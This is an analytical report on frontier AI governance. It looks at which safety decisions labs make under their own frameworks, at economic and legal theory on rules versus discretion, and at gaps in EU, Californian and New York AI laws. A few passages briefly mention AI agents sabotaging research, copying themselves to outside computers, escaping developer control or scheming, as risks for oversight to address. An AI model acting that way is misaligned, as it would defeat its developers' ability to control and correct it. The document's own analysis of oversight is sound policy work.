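# Safety decisions inside AI labs that external rules cannot specify in advance

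## Four safety decisions that developers make for themselves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their staff make many choices that affect public safety long before anyone outside has seen the model. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover some of these choices. The companies make many of the others under their own policies.

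Such a policy is usually called a safety framework. It sets out which risks the developer tests for and what the developer will do at each level of risk. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in all three places.

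Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives "meaningful" help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI then holds the model back from release until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the higher "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. The developer still has to decide how much help is meaningful and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

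### From research plan to release

Leaders and researchers first draw up a research plan, deciding what the next model should be able to do and how to divide staff and computing power among projects. In training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data, then practises tasks through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and can test any of them.

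Some of the tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could give serious help with harm such as making weapons or attacking computer systems. Others test alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI concedes that each of these methods has limits.

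Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets the model. Release to customers comes next, followed by monitoring, updates and incident handling. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses much the same division into research, internal deployment and external deployment, followed by incident response.

In practice the stages overlap. Engineers may be using one checkpoint while colleagues train the next, and a released model may go back for more training. Models can also do harm before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with products such as cars, which mainly endanger the people who use them, so a test before sale catches much of the risk. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. An employee can misuse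 the model. A model working as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own with software tools, might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. METR adds that a company can end the risks from employee misuse and from the model's own actions by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights.

### Where the four decisions fall

1. Choosing which capabilities to research belongs to the research plan, and the choice returns whenever a company moves people or computing power. It includes choosing which dangers to study. OpenAI tracks a danger closely if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or beyond remedy. On these criteria it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and made AI self-improvement a category of its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)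 does include a threshold for harmful manipulation.

2. Reading test results falls mainly between training and release, though it can come up at any checkpoint. In early August 2026 OpenAI had test scores and expert opinions on Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the conclusion that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack. More tests followed, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. For more than three weeks the company had to act on a result that it had not settled.

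3. Internal deployment raises the question of whether staff may use an unreleased model, and for what. Once a model reaches certain thresholds, Google DeepMind requires a review before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. For thresholds that concern misuse by outsiders, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release. The company itself decides which internal uses count as high-risk.

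4. Responding to early warning signs can become necessary at any stage. An early warning sign is an observation that suggests danger before serious harm has occurred and before anyone knows what the observation means: odd behaviour in training, say, or an alert from a monitoring system. After the 2026 breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the first results on Astra, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones.

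The law can reduce what developers decide for themselves by making them address a risk, but they may still choose how to address it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European requirements, does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI still calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand.

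### Who takes part

Researchers and engineers are usually the first to see how a new model behaves. Safety teams design the tests and write up the results. The arrangements above them differ from company to company. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group can also find that a threshold has not been crossed, or ask for deeper tests. It makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case comes under OpenAI's safety framework.

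Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft an assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic then informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's change log.

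Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section on governance thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. The structure is easier to see at OpenAI and Anthropic, where executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial results normally make the final decision.

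Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from two kinds of document. In a system card, published with a model, the developer describes how it tested the model and why it decided to release it. In a risk report, the developer states the risk from its models and argues that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything, and they can cover models that only its staff use. It may black out parts of the public version, but at least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public has been misled.

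### Rules, standards, discretion and culture

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, a general requirement whose content police, courts and drivers work out case by case. A lorry driver who feels slightly tired but has broken no limit on working hours may wonder whether to stop at the next lay-by. If the applicable rules leave that choice to the driver, it is a discretionary safety decision. In an AI company, a discretionary safety decision is a choice affecting safety that the applicable rules leave to the developer's judgment.

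Whether a tired driver stops may depend on the firm. In one firm, dispatchers thank drivers who stop and rearrange the deliveries. In another, dispatchers sigh, and drivers know that those who stop get the worst routes. Both firms can have the same written policy on fatigue but different safety cultures, meaning the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation's members treat risk when there is no rule to follow.

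### Why a rule may not settle a decision

Developers sometimes face situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be enough. Google DeepMind expects to choose some safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant capability level. OpenAI's 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical cyber capability undecided and required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. Sixteen months later, when Astra had possibly reached that threshold, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

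These statements deserve some caution because they come from companies that benefit from flexibility. More exact rules are possible. METR notes that two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical test scores. But a score may not reflect how dangerous a model is. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to bring them out.

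A clear rule can also leave much of the decision to the company if only the company knows whether the rule's condition has been met. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed in public, but it makes that determination itself. Google DeepMind judges whether its models are speeding up AI research partly from information about its own progress, which no outsider has in full. This problem is easier to fix than a failure of foresight, because inspectors with enough access and expertise could check many such facts. At present, as METR complains, companies are allowed to develop models in secret and announce them only on release.

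Events can also move faster than regulators can write rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a company can change its own policy far more quickly than a legislature can change a law. Some decisions must be made within minutes. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A regulator could have required this pause in advance, so speed alone does not put a decision beyond the reach of rules. But someone on the spot must still apply the rule and judge what is enough to establish that an alert is false.

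### The question

Suppose every developer of frontier models had to follow strong rules that an authority enforced. How much safety would still depend on judgment inside the company, and does that judgment depend on the company's culture?

The assumption that the rules bind every developer matters because some of today's discretion comes from competition. Anthropic no longer commits to reaching an acceptable level of risk regardless of what other developers do. It reasons that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. OpenAI reserves the right, under stated conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Industry-wide rules would remove much of the case for both reservations, but developers would still have to decide how to interpret the first results on Astra.

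Even if rules left a great deal to judgment, culture might not determine whether that judgment is good. A board's legal powers, the threat of lawsuits, or who holds the job of safety officer could matter more. Culture is indispensable only if companies with similar rules and procedures still decide differently because of their members' habits and priorities, and if no outside body could compensate for those differences.

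No single kind of evidence covers all of this. The theory of regulation can explain why laws leave gaps, but not how large the gaps are in AI. Legal texts set out what a company must do, not how its staff behave. Companies' own records show which reasons a developer chose to publish and whether they hold together, though it is much harder to tell whether those reasons drove the decision. An investigation of an incident can trace a warning through an organisation step by step, but it looks back from a known outcome, and one case cannot show how often similar warnings come to nothing. Outside reviewers may see confidential material, usually as much of it as the company agrees to show them. Research on other hazardous industries comes closest to testing whether culture changes outcomes, because it can compare many organisations over many years, but its results may not fully apply to AI. OpenAI's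 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* notes one obstacle, which is that each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, making it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power.

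## Theory: why some decisions cannot be written into rules

Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, but leave much of the content of a standard to the courts and regulators who later judge what people did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its economic comparison of the two on this difference in timing.

### When a rule is worth writing

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers must study the problem and choose an answer for situations that may never arise. Applying a standard takes more work, because a company may have to pay experts to predict what a court would call reasonable, and the court then has to examine the case. On Kaplow's analysis, rules are therefore better where the same situation comes up often, since lawmakers do the work once and everyone else reuses it.

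Suppose a rule costs 10 units to write and 0.1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 1 to write and 1 per case. After 10 cases, each has cost 11 in total. Over 100 cases, the rule costs 20 and the standard 101. But if the technology changes after 4 cases and makes the rule useless, the rule has cost 10.4 and the standard 5.

When a change in the technology makes a rule outdated, lawmakers have to write a new one, whereas a duty of reasonable care can stay in force. If every change requires a new rule, rules cost less in the long run only when at least 12 cases arise between changes. Frontier AI often produces fewer. For example, the question Astra raised, of what to do with a model that may have crossed a Critical threshold, does not come up often. Reporting duties are better suited to rules because every developer can answer the same questions about every model.

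These sums count the cost of working out what the law requires but leave out harm. With 4 cases, the rule costs 5.4 units more than the standard, so it is worth writing if it prevents more than 5.4 units of harm that the standard would allow. When one mistake could be catastrophic, lawmakers may reasonably write a rule even for something that happens once. Rarity is therefore a weak argument against rules in AI safety unless lawmakers also do not know what the rule should require.

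Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. A simple rule usually prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some dangerous conduct. Lawmakers can reduce both errors by adding detail, but only if they know which details matter.

### Who decides what nobody wrote down

A court may not reach a case until years after the event, and in the meantime somebody has to decide what to do with the model. Economists have studied a similar gap in private contracts.

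Grossman and Hart (1986) observe in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that a contract covering every eventuality would be too expensive to write. They divide the rights over an asset, such as a machine, into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer and later learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention another run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

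Their formal model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract and then invest in working together, for instance by putting effort into setting up a well-run firm. At the second, someone has to make production decisions that were too complicated to describe at the start but have since become clear. The managers can now bargain over these decisions, and Grossman and Hart assume they do so efficiently whoever owns the assets. Ownership still affects how the gains are divided, because an owner can refuse to go ahead if the talks fail and so gets a larger share. A manager who expects a small share will invest less at the first date, so giving control to one side weakens the other side's reason to invest.

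Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to exclude other people from an asset. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can do without this particular skipper and splits the 240 only with the customer, receiving 120 and gaining 20. Hart and Moore conclude that workers who need an asset will act partly in the interest of whoever controls access to it.

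An AI developer controls the weights of its unreleased models and can decide who may run them and for what. (If it rents its computers, the cloud company that owns them has some of this power too.) A safety researcher who has spent two years learning to test one company's models is in a position like the chef's, because some of that skill is useful only with access to those models, and the company can withdraw the access. Hart and Moore's argument implies that the researcher has a reason to favour the company's interests even without being told to.

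Unlike a publisher, a regulator can impose new terms without the developer's consent. Under Grossman and Hart's definition, the owner has all rights of use except those that the owner has given away or that the government or someone else has taken. Every legal requirement therefore reduces the developer's residual control, and the developer keeps whatever is left.

Owners can use that control well or badly. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a revised version of Hart's Nobel lecture, gives the example of private prisons, drawn from his work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. American governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, education and more in detail, but they specify much less about how guards use force and how well qualified they must be. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap guards who may not be able to handle violence,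 and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. But independence also gives a private warden more reason to look for better ways of rehabilitating prisoners. Hart thinks the case for private provision is weak in maximum security prisons and may be stronger in halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and new ideas matter more.

A frontier AI developer resembles both kinds of prison, because new safety techniques matter a great deal and so does preventing a rare disaster. A developer that is free to invent better safeguards is also free to cut back on those the law doesn't cover.

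### Requiring companies to plan

Lawmakers who cannot specify what a company should do can still require it to plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies laws that require companies to plan for a public goal but leave them flexibility in how to reach it. Food-safety laws of this kind require a processor to identify where food could become contaminated and work out how to control those points. The paper compares this approach with two more traditional ones. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based regulation prescribes a result, such as a maximum amount of soot, and lets the company choose the means.

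Regulators can prescribe a technology if one method works across the industry, which usually requires companies to be similar, but they don't need good measurements of the results. If they can measure results at reasonable cost, they can instead set a target and let companies meet it in different ways. Coglianese and Lazer consider management-based regulation suitable when companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily monitor results.

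Risk from frontier AI is certainly hard to measure, because nobody can directly observe how much a new model has raised the chance of a rare catastrophe, and test scores are an uncertain substitute. It is less clear that AI companies differ too much for common rules. There are only a few of them and they train broadly similar models, so regulators might be able to prescribe common measures for matters such as protecting model weights from theft. Management-based regulation looks more suitable for testing and for responding to surprises, where a method that works on one model may fail on the next.

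An earlier working paper by Coglianese and Lazer (2001) describes the approach as moving discretion from the government to the company, with regulators judging the company's management by general guidelines. The 2003 article finds that regulators still have to intervene at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what counts as "good management". *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, calls the government a "meta-regulator" in this arrangement because it directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee whether their management is adequate. A company might write an excellent plan and then ignore it, so the approach also has to be judged on its results. Several industries have records to study.

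### Nine safety practices, one at a time

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this reasoning to frontier AI. Their "principles" are close to Kaplow's standards but rely more on the company, which interprets the principle when it acts. The regulator then checks whether the company's behaviour fits the principle. Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum between principles and rules, and argue that the position should be chosen separately for each requirement.

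To decide how specific a requirement should be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standard-setting body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, should supply the detail. The answer depends on each body's expertise and incentives, how fast it can update a requirement, and whether anyone above it can check its work.

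The nine practices come from a list the British government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Schuett and colleagues stress that their framework is coarse and that they are unsure of many of the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Rather abstract: require a policy and describe its purpose and main parts | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
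| Model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a model's dangers) | Rather abstract, even in voluntary standards | Developers |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Mainly regulators |
| Security, including protection of weights | In the middle | Regulators and standard-setting bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; standard-setting bodies and companies for more of the rest |
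| Marks that identify AI-generated material | Rather specific where older standards exist, more abstract for new problems such as AI agents | Standard-setting bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on the risks of AI | Fairly abstract, with more detail on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for priorities; companies, academics and civil society for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standard-setting bodies for objectives; developers for techniques |
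| Control and audit of training data | Quite abstract for now | Mostly developers, though standard-setting bodies could recommend methods |

Reporting and evaluation show how the framework works. Governments already know roughly what information they want about a model, and companies may prefer to keep some of it secret. Both facts favour a specific reporting rule. Evaluation depends on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do by adjusting its instructions, giving it tools or training it further. The best method can differ sharply between models. Schuett and colleagues argue that the developer's staff know most about elicitation, and that a detailed testing rule could soon be obsolete.

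The list covers the four decisions in this report unevenly. The practice on evaluation corresponds to reading test results. The practice on research covers the study of risks but not the choice of which new capabilities to build. Internal deployment and early warning signs have no entries of their own, although a safety framework can deal with both.

For the near term, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and write specific rules only where they already know enough. They would combine this with intensive oversight by regulators who can investigate and correct bad practice, some of whom might work permanently in the developers' offices. Before deploying a new system, developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe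 enough. Independent organisations would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would also need to build expertise urgently. As good practice emerges and regulators learn, the requirements should probably become more specific.

The recommendations rest on seven stated assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
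- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if any of these is wrong. They also admit that misaligned incentives could support either approach, because a company may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests.

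Much depends on the assumption that regulators can judge what they cannot specify. This is plausible in general, since a person can recognise a sound bridge design without being able to produce one. In AI, it is hard to reconcile with the argument about elicitation. If only the developer's staff know how to bring out a model's full abilities, a regulator will struggle to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to consult independent experts when they lack the knowledge themselves, but those experts would need access to the model and time to work with it.

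### Does it follow that only the company can decide?

A crude rule can settle almost any decision. Schuett and colleagues mention limits on the computing power used in training and lists of capabilities that models may not have. A low enough limit on computing power would prevent Astra from being trained, leaving no test results to interpret, but it would also stop many harmless and useful models. When people say that no rule can specify a decision, they usually mean that no rule available today could settle it without serious errors. A developer might argue that it must therefore make the decision itself, but this doesn't follow, because lawmakers may still prefer the rule's errors to the developer's.

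Even when no rule covers a decision, a court or regulator can judge it afterwards. Under a duty of reasonable care, they can examine what the developer knew and penalise it for a bad decision. The prospect of a penalty should make the developer more careful beforehand.

But the court rules only after someone has made the decision, and compensation cannot undo every kind of harm. Penalties also deter less when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society, but a company that could pay at most $200 billion in damages reduces its expected liability by only $200 million, so the threat of a lawsuit does not justify the expense. Regulators who can step in before anything goes wrong avoid part of this problem if they learn of the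 decision in time.

Lawmakers could also write a rule about who bears the burden of doubt. Without defining a dangerous test result, the rule could require a developer to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the developer can show that it has not. A duty to submit a convincing safety case before deployment works in much the same way. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, such a rule would have required the company to immediately treat the model as if it had.

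A strong objection to leaving ambiguous cases to the developer is that lawmakers can decide how doubtful cases should be settled by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm and that holding back a safe one would lose 2 units of benefit. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100*p* from releasing it and 2(1 − *p*) from holding it back. The two are equal when *p* is 2/102, or about 2 per cent. Above that, holding the model back is better. Lawmakers can work this out without knowing anything about a particular model.

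Somebody still has to estimate *p*, and the estimate may depend on whether a tester thinks another month of elicitation would uncover more. No test removes all doubt, so somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough. The rule stops the developer from treating uncertainty as permission, but the developer, or whoever reviews its case, must still weigh the evidence. The burden of doubt also matters only once someone has noticed a doubt. If an engineer dismisses a strange log entry as a software fault, nobody will ask the company to prove anything. The approach is also hard to apply to early research, because a team can seldom show where the work will lead before starting it.

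Rules can become more specific over time as knowledge improves, as Schuett and colleagues expect. Kaplow's reasoning also implies that a rule becomes cheaper than discretion once a situation has recurred often enough and the technology has settled. On this view, today's discretion is temporary, like the judgment early engineers had to use on matters that building codes now cover.

Regulators may well catch up on any given problem, but new ones will arise while developers keep building more capable models. More experience does not always lead to more specific rules, either. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved very burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues warn against leaning too heavily on this history because nuclear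 regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry they regulated. Rules would have a better chance of catching up if AI progress slowed, either on its own or because governments deliberately slowed it.

Another solution, used in contracts, is to **transfer the decision** without specifying what it should be. Hart describes a study of start-up companies by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors' contracts often tie control to financial performance. If earnings fall below a set level, for instance, the investor may take control of the board, but the contract does not list what the investor should do then. A law could similarly transfer a decision about a model to an outside body when some condition is met. However, dangerous capabilities are harder to verify than earnings, and the outside body would need enough knowledge to use its power well.

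Economists who defend the idea of residual control do not think ownership is the only possible answer to an incomplete contract. Hart discusses a criticism by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who designed a procedure for making people reveal what a court cannot check. In one version, a coal mine's manager states the cost of supplying a power plant. If the plant claims the true cost is lower, the manager pays a large fine and is offered a price halfway between the two figures. A truthful manager will refuse, because the sale would lose money, and the plant must then pay an equal fine. Accepting shows that the manager lied. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a procedure and suspects that people are not rational enough for it. AI regulators would face a more basic obstacle, because the procedure works only if the challenger already knows the true cost, and regulators usually know less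 about a model than its developer does.

Even when rules cannot specify a decision in advance, the company need not be the only one with a say in it. Courts can penalise bad decisions, lawmakers can settle which way doubt should count, and the law can give some decisions to someone else. Each arrangement still relies on someone's judgment, and much of the early judgment will be the developer's while it controls the model and has the best information about it. Discretion will therefore remain even under strong rules. How much remains cannot be worked out from this argument, because it depends on what particular laws say and how much regulators can see inside the companies.

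Theory explains even less about how well developers will use their discretion. In Grossman and Hart's model, people respond to gains and losses, so two companies with the same assets, information and penalties should make the same choice. Coglianese and Nash consider a company's internal management vital to explaining its behavior, and reject the view of a company as a "black box" that merely calculates the risk of punishment. If they are right, two developers could respond differently to the same ambiguous result under the same law.

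## What current AI laws decide and what they leave open

How much discretion developers keep depends on what each law requires. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), in January 2026.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets out how developers can comply. SB 53 became law in September 2025.

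New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but legislators then repealed that text and replaced it with the New York State Legislature's current *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply yet. Developers can already register, and the state's Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a similar law.

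AIREA, introduced in September 2025, remains a proposal. A year later, OpenAI and California's governor were still calling for national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### Who has to comply

The two state laws cover developers based on numerical thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties that affect the four decisions apply only to large developers.

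These rules are easy to apply but leave a gap. Suppose a new laboratory raises $10 billion from investors, trains an extremely capable model and sells nothing. Because it has no revenue, it would not need to publish a safety framework or send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, though it would still have to report certain serious incidents. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027, and those updates could close the gap if the legislature adopts them.

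### Choosing which capabilities to research

None of the four laws prohibits a developer from pursuing a particular capability. European duties begin when training begins. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its "large pre-training run", as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply with the Code. By the time that run begins, the developer has chosen what to build and committed much of the computing power.

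The laws do more to settle which dangers a developer must study. METR's template always includes four: attacks on computer systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Mass persuasion that leads to none of these falls outside the state definition. A developer that dropped persuasion from its research on dangers, as OpenAI did in its framework, would still have to deal with it in Europe but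 probably not in California or New York.

### Reading test results

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act lists the same subjects but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which gives a regulator somewhat better grounds to reject a vague framework. Neither law sets these thresholds itself.

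Both laws require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes once-voluntary promises enforceable. If a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the Attorney General can sue. But a company can promise little in the first place, or change its promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

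Europe's Code similarly lets signatories "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" and set their own criteria for accepting a risk, as Kwon and Casper point out. METR's template contains one possible tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time at offensive hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR adds that the Code lets developers choose other definitions. Each company must therefore decide whether eight hours is the right figure, and later whether a model that solves 45 per cent of the problems might solve more with better tools.

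OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous capability in Astra. SB 53 does not determine whether a developer in that position must treat the model as having the capability. That depends on the developer's framework and, if the framework is ambiguous, on whoever interprets it.

AIREA would involve the government more directly. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Evaluations would cover dangers such as "scheming behavior" and loss of control, and a developer that did not comply could not deploy its model. Officials could then judge an unclear result for themselves, but the ban would apply only to models that the developer releases to others.

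### Using models inside the company

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment: the laws' scope is unclear, assessments cannot keep up as systems change, and regulators lack information.

The clearest example of unclear scope is the word "extensively" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes use by the developer's own staff. Neither law defines "extensively", so the developer decides which internal uses count. Fifty engineers might use a new model for a week to fix software faults, or one research team might run thousands of copies overnight to design experiments, and the developer could classify either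 as extensive or not.

The lack of a definition for "extensively" may matter less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because another item on the same list requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited. Only the review before the decision depends on the word. New York's new AI office could define it using its general power to make regulations under the RAISE Act. SB 53 contains no comparable power, and "extensively" is not among the terms that the Department of Technology must review.

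In Europe, it is unclear whether the Act covers internal use at all. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use". Its provisions on general-purpose models, however, refer only to placing a model on the market. To argue that these provisions can also cover internal use, Kwon and Casper cite Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually work with a model through tools and connections to company computers, so they conclude that the Act covers most models in internal use. Their reading is plausible, but no court has tested it. It also concerns use within the EU, so a model that only employees in San Francisco can reach is a harder case.

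AIREA defines deployment more narrowly, as only releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for years without triggering the ban on deployment.

The second problem is that assessments happen at fixed moments, while engineers can modify an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable. The state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer determines when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. If the company treats each small change as immaterial, it never has to disclose anything between its regular reports on internal use. In California, those reports are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule"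 that the developer specifies. In New York, the state office must agree to any other schedule.

The Code of Practice relies more on events than on dates. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the original case for its safety has been "materially undermined", for example because the model has gained access to more tools. This suits a changing system better than fixed dates would, but the provider judges when that point has been reached. METR's template has more precise triggers. It calls for lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools. It also leaves space for the developer to justify the trigger points it has chosen.

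The third gap, regulators' lack of information, is clearest in AIREA. The Department of Energy could demand a company's weights, but only if it already knew the company had a model worth examining. Customers, journalists and independent researchers draw attention to released models, but nobody outside the company can do this for an internal one. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register their identity, owners and contact details with New York, but not the models they are running. California has no register of developers. In Europe, signatories must send the AI Office a detailed report when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive the safety framework, a "high-level description" of the company's processes.

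California has since begun to address how companies' reports are checked. Xinhua reports that, under two laws signed on 9 September 2026, the state will set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and create a register of AI auditors by 2029. SB 53 still requires a developer only to describe how it approaches using outside assessors.

### Responding to early warning signs

California and New York laws set deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident." California requires a developer to report one within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. In both states, the developer must report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

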